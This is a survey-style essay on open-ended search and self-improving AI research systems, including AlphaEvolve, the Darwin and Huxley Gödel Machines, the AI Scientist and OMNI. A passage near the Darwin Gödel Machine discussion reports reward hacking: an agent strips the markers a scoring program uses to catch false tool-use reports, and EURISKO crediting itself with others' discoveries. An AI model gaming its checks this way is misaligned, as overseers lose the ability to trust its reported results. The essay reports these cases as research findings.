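Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the techniques in Lenat's program AM were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. They used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, which is that others can build little on an impressive program if its theoretical content is unclear. Lenat published a reply, but the objection also affects his diagnosis of why AM stopped making discoveries, because outsiders cannot easily tell which part of a program failed if they don't know which parts produced its discoveries.

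The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a similar point three years later in *Lenat's AM program* (1987). He counted three explanations that Lenat had given, alone or with colleagues. The first was about heuristics, the second was about the encoding, and the third was that such programs need vast general knowledge about the world. Dietterich said that nobody had tested any of them rigorously.

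Dietterich hypothesized that AM's operations generated a space already dense in interesting concepts, so that even a brute-force search would have done well. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had some evidence for this: he applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, among other things, without changing the internal code of the starting concepts. If Dietterich was right, AM may have slowed down because it had left the dense region, and better heuristics or a better encoding might not have helped much. Dietterich was still testing the idea when he wrote.

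Researchers are now better placed to run the missing experiments. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which programs define mathematical concepts and prove theorems. They used it to study how a program could learn to judge what is interesting, something Lenat had written into AM by hand. In such an environment, an experimenter could wait for a search to stall and then change the encoding, the searcher or the budget while keeping the other two fixed.

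## Can AI systems improve AI by collecting stepping stones?

EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics, but Lenat still removed the bad ones and rewarded the good ones. In 2019, Clune proposed automating much more with what he called an AI-generating algorithm. It would learn network architectures, learning rules and training environments, and so produce more capable AI without a person designing each part.

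### Clune's three pillars

Clune contrasted his idea with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually has to combine them. He thought nearly the whole field was working this way without saying so. He also doubted that the field was organised to combine the blocks, because science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, and combining dozens of blocks might take something like the Apollo programme.

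His alternative has three "pillars". The first is the automatic search for architectures, which by 2019 had produced networks that beat hand-designed ones on standard image benchmarks. The second is meta-learning, in which an outer program adjusts a network over many tasks until it gets better at learning new ones. For example, the outer program might look for starting values from which the network needs only a little ordinary training. The third is the automatic creation of training environments, and POET was an early attempt at it. Clune considered this pillar the hardest. He pointed out that a program can become superb at Go by playing against itself, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry that way, because the world it plays in never changes.

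Deception is a problem here too, because someone has to decide what the environment generator should aim for. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagined giving IQ tests to bacteria and breeding from the best performers. The test could not guide the search until something about as intelligent as a child already existed.

Clune's optimism came partly from the history of computer vision. People first tried to write vision programs by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the whole task and did better. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in machine learning methods too.

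He also argued that this is the only approach known to work. Darwinian evolution is a very simple algorithm that began with simple replicators and eventually produced human minds. Clune himself raised the objection that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He left open which features of natural evolution a program must copy and which it can replace with something that takes less computation. Until someone answers that, evolution shows that such an algorithm can exist, but not that running one is practical. Evolution is also a single case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had failed, so it is weak evidence of how often such a process succeeds.

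### Language models as the source of variation

Clune wanted an algorithm that would start from scratch. Pretrained language models have already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so researchers can skip much of that work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this change to Evolution through Large Models, a method from Lehman and colleagues that replaces random mutations to programs with edits by a language model trained on code.

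A random change to a long program usually breaks it. AM had similar trouble once its definitions reached half a page. A language model can make a coherent change across many lines, such as swapping one sorting method for another, so more of its candidates work. In the branching calculation, this raises p, the chance that a candidate succeeds.

A search that relies on a language model draws on what people have written, so its success is not evidence that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence unaided. Researchers now mostly leave the language model unchanged and search for better code to put around it. This code, often called a scaffold or harness, determines which tools the model can use, what instructions it receives and how many attempts it makes. This is less ambitious than Clune's goal, since it changes neither the network's architecture nor its learning rule.

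### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, an early success that Google DeepMind (2025) dates to 2023, paired a language model with a program that scored the model's suggestions. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) credit it with better rules for packing items into bins and with new results on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line.

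FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that FunSearch did not benefit from a larger language model, whereas AlphaEvolve performs better with a better one.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

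1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Show these programs and their scores to a language model and ask it for changes.
3. Apply the changes and run the scoring function, starting with easy tests so that weak candidates drop out early.
4. Store promising programs in the database, where later rounds can draw on them.

The database borrows from MAP-Elites, so a program can survive without being the best overall.

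Novikov and colleagues tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that in this setting for 56 years.

AlphaEvolve also improved the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is literally self-improvement, but it is modest. Halving the training time would take 69 successive 1% cuts, and faster training makes a model cheaper to train but not necessarily better at finding the next cut.

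Google now sells AlphaEvolve, as its engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced. Using it well can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions.

### What these searches spend their time on

A high final score doesn't show that a search needed stepping stones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how each search progressed as well as its final result. They recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four similar systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming.

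The routes to the best programs were short, typically six changes from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming contests. Most of the remaining work went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and this share rose during almost every run. Some of this repetition is sensible, because undoing a bad change restores old code. But a search that keeps restoring deleted code explores less than its number of candidates suggests.

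The systems changed numerical settings more often than anything else, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues then used a standard optimiser to tune the settings of programs from the middle of mathematics runs, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run, so the second half of the search on those problems had mostly been a slow way of tuning settings.

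*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing elaborate systems with simple ones in several fields. It warned that an apparent improvement can come from expert knowledge built into the setup rather than from the search method. Neither paper shows that archives are useless, and 100 iterations is a short run. But good results from this kind of system are weak evidence for stepping stones unless someone also tests a version that discards them.

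### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Such a test exists for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a program that can change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so their system makes a change and then tests it. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors.

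Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it. The starting agent was deliberately basic. It could run commands and edit files, but its editing tool could only replace a whole file at a time. From there, the system ran for 80 iterations, each of which produced a new agent as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the records of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
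3. Have the parent make that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that changing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

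An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score and on how many working children it already has. If α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of children, its weight is:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three invented agents, the numbers come out like this:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
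|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A hill-climber would always choose A. Here B is the most likely to be chosen as the parent because nobody has tried building on it yet, and even C has a reasonable chance.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it doesn't measure novelty in Lehman and Stanley's sense. It counts an agent's children and ignores its behaviour, so two nearly identical agents would both receive the full bonus. The system therefore avoids having to choose a behaviour measure, which is difficult, and depends on the language model to suggest changes that really differ.

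The team tested agents on SWE-bench, which consists of reported faults to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower final score on the full benchmark suggests that the search partly selected an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

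The changes were practical. Agents could now view selected lines of a file, replace short passages, make several attempts at a task and use another model to pick the best one. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When the team put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting agent. A similar swap on Polyglot raised the score by only about one percentage point.

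### How much did the archive help?

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

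The version that always modifies the latest agent has no archive, and it made almost no progress. This is only weak evidence for stepping stones, because without an archive the system can't go back after a bad change, so one mistake handicaps every later agent. Saving a copy of the best version would avoid that problem without collecting stepping stones.

The version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer comparison. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on each benchmark. The remaining third, roughly 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is a better estimate of how much building on agents that were not the best at the time helped the search.

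Even that estimate is uncertain, because eight points on 50 tasks is a difference of four tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap is larger than the variation between those runs. But without similar repeats of the reduced versions, it is unclear how much luck affected their scores.

The family tree from the SWE-bench run adds some direct evidence that low-scoring agents can matter. Two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents but later had descendants that beat all their predecessors. A strict hill-climber would have abandoned both, though it might have found an equally good agent by another route.

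The table also supports the idea that better programmers make better improvements. When the starting agent made every modification, the gains were again about a third smaller on SWE-bench, and the reduction was slightly larger on Polyglot.

### Does an agent's score predict its descendants?

The archive would matter most if an agent's current score were a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, by comparing the scores they used to choose parents with how productive each agent's lineage was in the long run. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 across both systems and two benchmarks.

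The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line fit would account for, here about 7% to 19%. So the score that guided the search did not reflect most of what made an agent a good ancestor. This is closer to a direct measurement of stepping stones than a comparison of final results is.

The correlations are still positive, so a higher score was, on average, a weak but useful sign of good descendants. This fits the finding that always building on the best agent achieved about two thirds of the gain. In the finger trap, by contrast, the wrong move scores higher at the decisive moment. If that were typical of coding agents, good scores would go with poor descendants or be unrelated to them.

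Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of tests passed by the whole family:

clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / all tests they took

Suppose one agent passes 5 of 10 tests and its children pass 9 of 30. Together they have passed 14 of 40, or 35%. Another agent passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 18 of 30, so its family has passed 22 of 40, or 55%. The system would usually build on the second agent, although the first did better on its own. It chooses partly at random, so that a family that has taken few tests can still be chosen.

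The clade score correlated much more strongly with long-run productivity, at 0.63 on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other. Some of that advantage is expected, because the score already includes early results from the family whose future it predicts. On SWE-bench, the system reached 56.7%, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% for the earlier systems, using less than half the computing time.

The method improves the final score only slightly and doesn't remove the original difficulty. An agent with no children has only its own score, so the search can't identify it as a stepping stone without first building on it. The clade score does let the search identify a promising family earlier. For an automated researcher, the equivalent would be to judge an idea by the experiments that grew out of it, which requires a budget for following up ideas that look mediocre.

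### Learning from the rest of the archive

In these systems, an agent improves by studying one of its own failures. The archive supplies parents, but the agent doesn't use the other agents' experience. Two projects from 2026 try to use that experience.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own results across several tasks to find a common weakness. It can also look at how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task, and adapt whatever worked to its own code. The second is a form of recombination, though the system doesn't paste code from one agent into another.

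Comparing failed tasks narrows down the likely cause of a failure. If one failed task depends on abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another on 3, 4, 5 and 6, a single weakness that caused both failures must be in 3 or 4. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved code scored 96.9% when moved to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Liu and colleagues also proved that comparisons speed up the search, but only in a simplified model that leaves out deception. In the model, an agent has L traits, d of them wrong, and solves a task that needs k right traits with probability ((L − d)/L)ᵏ. With 20 traits, 5 of them wrong, and tasks that need 3, the chance is 42%. Correcting one trait raises it to 51%. Because every correction helps, the search never has to accept a worse agent on the way to a better one. The proof therefore supports better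 diagnosis, which is useful whether or not stepping stones are hard to recognise.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) started from a related observation about an earlier method, Group-Evolving Agents. In one run, on nine of 60 tasks, the best agent failed but at least one other agent in the population succeeded. The search had found those abilities without combining them in one agent. But some of the gap may be luck. If ten agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, at least one will succeed 89% of the time, even though none is good at it.

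Population-centred evolution compares all the available records for a task before changing an agent. For one SWE-bench task, the 17 records contained six solutions and ten empty answers. Allowing more attempts had not reliably fixed the problem. The comparison traced it to the code that ended a session, which never checked whether the agent had produced an answer. The next agent included that check.

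Using the same models and starting agent as Group-Evolving Agents, the method scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, which is 3.2 and 5.9 points higher. It scored higher in every repeated run, two on one benchmark and three on the other. It also narrowed the gap between the population and its best agent by 30% on SWE-bench and almost closed it on Polyglot. These results suggest that a search can store stepping stones and still waste them if it has no way to share discoveries between branches.

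### The AI Scientist

All these systems work towards a score that people chose. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, attempts the rest of the research process as well, generating ideas, running experiments, and writing and reviewing papers. The work appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Li and colleagues put the cost of a paper from the first version at $6 to $15. The second version uses tree search.

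That version produced the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop. In 2025 the team chose three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. The paper reported that a way of training networks to combine familiar parts had not worked as hoped. The workshop specialised in negative results like this and was much less selective than the main conference.

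The episode shows that a system can take an idea from conception to a paper that some experts find acceptable. People chose the three submissions and only one succeeded, so the result doesn't establish how often the system can do this. It also doesn't establish whether the system can collect stepping stones, because later research would have to build on the result. Even a failed method could help later researchers by saving them from trying it, but acceptance at a workshop doesn't measure this. Nothing in the paper made the AI Scientist better at research.

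Li and colleagues think such systems still produce limited results, probably because language models struggle to judge whether their findings are important or even correct. That is why the team's own system works only on problems that people have defined and a computer can score.

### What stays fixed

None of these systems can change everything that Clune's proposal would open to the search:

| System | What it may change | Language model | Judge |
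|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program, and optionally its own prompts | Fixed during a search | Scoring function from the user |
| Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | An agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Fixed | Coding benchmark |
| Population-centred evolution | An agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Fixed | Coding benchmark |
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and papers | Fixed | Its own reviewer, then human reviewers |

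The fixed model limits how much the system can gain from better scaffolding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training program to update the model. They left that out because of the computation it would require. A single run of their system on SWE-bench already took about two weeks, and training a new language model for each candidate would take vastly more computing power. Computing power for experiments would then limit progress, even if good ideas remained plentiful.

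A fixed benchmark can run out of unsolved tasks, just as the original POET could run out of obstacles. A score of 96.7% on Polyglot leaves only about seven of its 225 tasks unsolved. With so few left, a search has little basis for choosing between two good agents, even if many improvements are still possible. Clune's third pillar was meant to prevent this by producing new problems along with new solvers. Zhang and colleagues mention evolving the tasks as a possible next step, but their system doesn't do it.

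The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its archive, its rule for choosing parents or the procedure that suggested improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can rewrite that procedure. The paper points out that the original procedure was designed for coding benchmarks, which limited the system's ability to improve itself at anything else.

Letting a system influence how it is scored is riskier. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these false reports. Like EURISKO's heuristic that got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries, the agent raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, lists similar failures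 from two years of such work, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use.

Some researchers now let part of the evaluator evolve. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent and gives an opinion before the full Polyglot test. A changing reviewer could keep finding new faults after a fixed test has become too easy, but a rising score might then mean either that the agents have improved or that the reviewer has become more lenient. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) outlines a loop in which a frozen evaluator scores each agent. This keeps the scores comparable, but any mistake in the evaluator affects every agent it scores.

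## Who decides which new ideas are interesting?

The coding agents in these experiments had benchmarks for telling better changes from worse ones. An open-ended search also has to choose among ideas that nobody has a test for, and nearly all of them are worthless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent could keep learning to rearrange silverware forever, because each slightly different arrangement would be both new and learnable.

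An open-ended search needs a judge to decide which new ideas are interesting. Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean roughly "worth learning and sufficiently new." The judge limits the search much as an encoding does, because later discoveries can't build on ideas the judge has rejected.

### A definition with an observer in it

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer, who may be a person or a program. The observer sees a process turn out one product after another and tries to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the process. The process is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

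- **Novelty:** there is always a later product that is harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more products makes any given later one easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The table applies this to three processes, with invented losses for an observer who has already got used to the first two.

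| Process | 40th product, after seeing 10 | 80th product, after seeing 10 | 40th product, after seeing 30 | 80th product, after seeing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television noise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Repeating pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research literature | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

Someone watching television noise soon learns that every brightness is equally likely. After that, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and watching for longer doesn't improve the viewer's predictions. If a remote control keeps switching the set to a new random kind of noise, each switch may be a surprise, but the process isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

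A light that flashes red, green and blue in turn fails for a simpler reason. Once the observer knows the order, every flash is predictable.

Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper makes the later ones less surprising.

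Hughes and colleagues don't mention interest in their definition, but they account for it through the loss, which reflects the features the observer considers worth predicting. For example, a student reading a paper may ignore its font and pay close attention to its method. This makes the idea of interest precise but leaves open how to choose the loss.

### Different observers, different answers

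AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, looks different to players of different skill. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version of the program by its results against that strategy, would never find any version novel. A strong player would be surprised by the program and could learn from it. An average player would eventually stop learning, because the program's style would be too strange to imitate.

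Open-endedness also depends on memory. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and will struggle with an article on the chain rule if they have forgotten what a derivative is. By this definition, mathematics would stop being open-ended for people, though it might remain so for AI programs, if most new proofs were like the Unique Games paper, which Moshkovitz called impossible to read without AI.

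Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset. They allow that it might still recombine ideas in an open-ended way if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

A process can meet both conditions without exploring widely. Hughes and colleagues mention programs modelled on AlphaZero that lost to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, so the programs had left easy parts of the game unexplored even after years' worth of surprising play. They warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems. An automated researcher could therefore be open-ended in this sense and still explore only a small part of machine learning.

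### Asking a language model what is interesting

Researchers have often tried to write a formula for how interesting an idea is. According to Zhang and colleagues, these formulas tend to fail in the way Goodhart's law describes, where a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Novelty search had this problem in the maze without outer walls.

OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that people constantly write about what interests and bores them. It first measures learning progress, which is how much an agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. This steers training away from tasks that are far too easy or too hard. OMNI then gives the language model a list of what the agent can already do, and the model labels the other tasks interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001 and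 rescales all the chances to add up to one.

Suppose one interesting task and 90 boring ones show equal learning progress. Without the judge, the agent would practise the interesting task about 1% of the time. With the judge, it would practise that task about 92% of the time (1/(1 + 90 × 0.001)).

Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They counted 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting. They added 90 repetitive variants, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a simple grid world with 1,364 possible instructions, and a realistic simulated kitchen with unlimited tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs.

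| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress plus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it seldom practised them. Skills from the interesting tasks evidently carried over to the boring ones. The agent with the judge did almost as well as one that used correct labels supplied by the researchers.

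The Crafter test was easy for a judge because the researchers had decided in advance what was interesting, and most of the distractions were repetitive tasks. The judge also handled distractions made by combining or rewording tasks. The test did not require it to recognise a strange idea that would prove useful later.

In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4 invented its own tasks, while the other two methods drew on random tasks that were usually too hard. GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come largely from proposing tasks the agent could learn, rather than from how interesting those tasks were.

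### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC*, the follow-up, removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, including failures, and describes a new one. A model then writes the simulated world and its rewards as a Python program. A second judge compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The paper compares this process to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then checks the literature to see whether it is new. It suggests that seeing only part of the archive may even help creativity.

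In one run of 200 rounds, the system skipped training and counted every task as learnable. It started from three tasks without moving objects and generated new ones with moving platforms, levers, and games in which the robot kicked a ball past obstacles. In a shorter run with training, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second judge rejected only one. Most of the selection must therefore have happened when the first model proposed tasks.

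The developers also ran one version without the archive and another without any request for interesting tasks. Both produced significantly less varied tasks, measured by how many cells the tasks filled on a map of task descriptions and code. The full system also scored higher on the extended version of ANNECS. This is weaker evidence, because that score used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, and the full system had also prompted a language model for interesting tasks.

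### Would such a judge reject the strangest ideas?

A language model learns what is interesting from what people have already written, so it may give lower ratings to the ideas that differ most from existing writing. When many researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, a model trained on their papers might well have preferred those methods too.

The harm depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose a discovery lies five odd-looking steps away, and the judge accepts each step 60% of the time. If its mistakes are random, about 8% of attempts get through all five steps, and the search can try again. If the judge always rejects one of the steps because nothing in its training resembles that step, trying again won't help.

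*OMNI-EPIC* offers a partial reply. It reports that an online search didn't find the tasks its system generated, and it notes that even familiar tasks would be useful for training. It also suggests that a judge might be able to assess ideas far outside human writing if it could see a growing archive of discoveries, but it leaves this for future work.

The archive makes it easier to judge whether an idea is new, since the judge can compare it with what is already there. It helps less with deciding whether the idea is worth pursuing. Human experts also learned from the past, so the objection applies to them too, although they at least differ in what they have read and done.

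Zhang and colleagues expect any judge to develop faults once another system optimises against it, so they propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback. This would catch ideas that only look interesting to the judge, but it would not recover a stepping stone that both the judge and people fail to recognise.

### How well do models judge research proposals?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

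The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%, little better than chance. After discussion, it rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart, which brought agreement to 77%. This gives models a clearer target, but it removes the proposals that divide experts, which could easily include an unusual stepping stone.

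The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues describe this score as narrowly above chance, and none of the other models was clearly better than guessing.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question when both address the same one. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but an automated researcher planning its next experiment would constantly have to choose between proposals that address the same question.

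Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement therefore does not seem to improve automatically with other skills.

The test in *TASTE* may understate what people and models can do. One reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little computation and apparently couldn't search the web. The labels also record experts' preferences, so a model would lose points for disagreeing even if the experts were wrong.

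Other tests replace preferences with something easier to measure. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research taste. One reason for doubt is that useful ideas can develop slowly. Diffusion models, for example, took about five years to become competitive.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a proposal's method is sound, which is a narrower question than whether the idea is interesting. It uses 1,099 proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the reviewers' scores as labels. The models often rated weak proposals as sound. Harsher instructions mostly made them reject good proposals instead, which in an open-ended search could discard stepping stones to later discoveries.

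### When a growing archive stops spreading

Even a judge that correctly recognises new ideas can give a misleading picture of progress. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026) found an example in *QD-Rec*, a system that recommends items from a fixed list and explains why each might be useful. In one test, it chose from 17,511 machine learning papers for an imaginary researcher. A language model compared each new recommendation with the three most similar ones in the archive. The system kept the recommendation if the model judged it novel. Otherwise, the recommendation replaced its nearest neighbour only if it was better.

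The archive kept growing over 1,000 evaluations, but its spread, measured by how much the entries differed on average, changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues think this is probably because the judge compares each new entry only with its three nearest neighbours. An entry can differ from all three and still lie within the region the archive already covers.

The same thing happens with points on a line. If eleven points are evenly spaced along 10 metres, the average distance between all pairs is 4 metres. If a search fills the gaps evenly until there are 101 points, each new point is in a previously empty place, but the average distance falls to 3.4 metres and the line is still 10 metres long.

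Filling gaps can be worthwhile, and the average quality of the recommendations kept rising. An average distance can also be small even if a few entries are very far from the rest. One number isn't enough, because average distance and coverage ranked two systems differently in the same experiments. For a researcher interested in open-endedness, the full system kept 730 recommendations and covered 44% of a map of the possibilities. A simpler version that picked papers at random kept 690 but covered 47%, although its entries were slightly closer together on average.

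Other searches use the same kind of check. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolve small language models together with the tasks that test them, and a judge compares each new task with its three nearest neighbours. They also discard models that write gibberish and tasks that no model can solve.

The resulting models were also tested on benchmarks that were not used in the search. A question counted as solved if at least one model in a group of eight got it right. By this measure, the groups beat a single much larger model by about 10% on average. Their average gain over eight attempts by one ordinary small model was only about 2%, and one of the four model families did slightly worse.

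## Are the research ideas of language models narrower than those of people?

A judge can choose only from the ideas that a system proposes. If a language model keeps proposing similar ideas, an automated researcher would explore only a small part of its field, even with a perfect judge. Several research groups have tested whether models propose a narrower range of ideas than people do by comparing their proposals, without carrying the proposals out.

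Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a system write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language research. After they removed ideas that were very similar to an earlier one on the same topic, only about 200 of the 4,000 remained. Expert reviewers nevertheless gave the system's best ideas higher novelty scores than ideas from human researchers, averaging 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. These scores rate ideas individually, so they don't measure how often the system repeats itself.

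### Measuring how far ideas spread

Most of these comparisons use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If eᵢ is the embedding of idea i, scaled to length 1, the cosine distance between two ideas is 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ. It is 0 for identical embeddings and 1 for embeddings at right angles. The breadth of a set of n ideas is the average distance over all pairs:

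breadth = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Three ideas at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) are 0.2, 0.4 and 1 apart, so their breadth is 0.53. If the third idea were a copy of the first, the breadth would fall to 0.13.

The similarity between embeddings also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give two examples from a study of fitness ideas. Two people suggested eating more fruit, but phrased it so differently that the similarity was only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because it gave both sensors, tracking and an app. A comparison based on raw text can therefore exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are than a model's.

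### Ideas from 155 research areas

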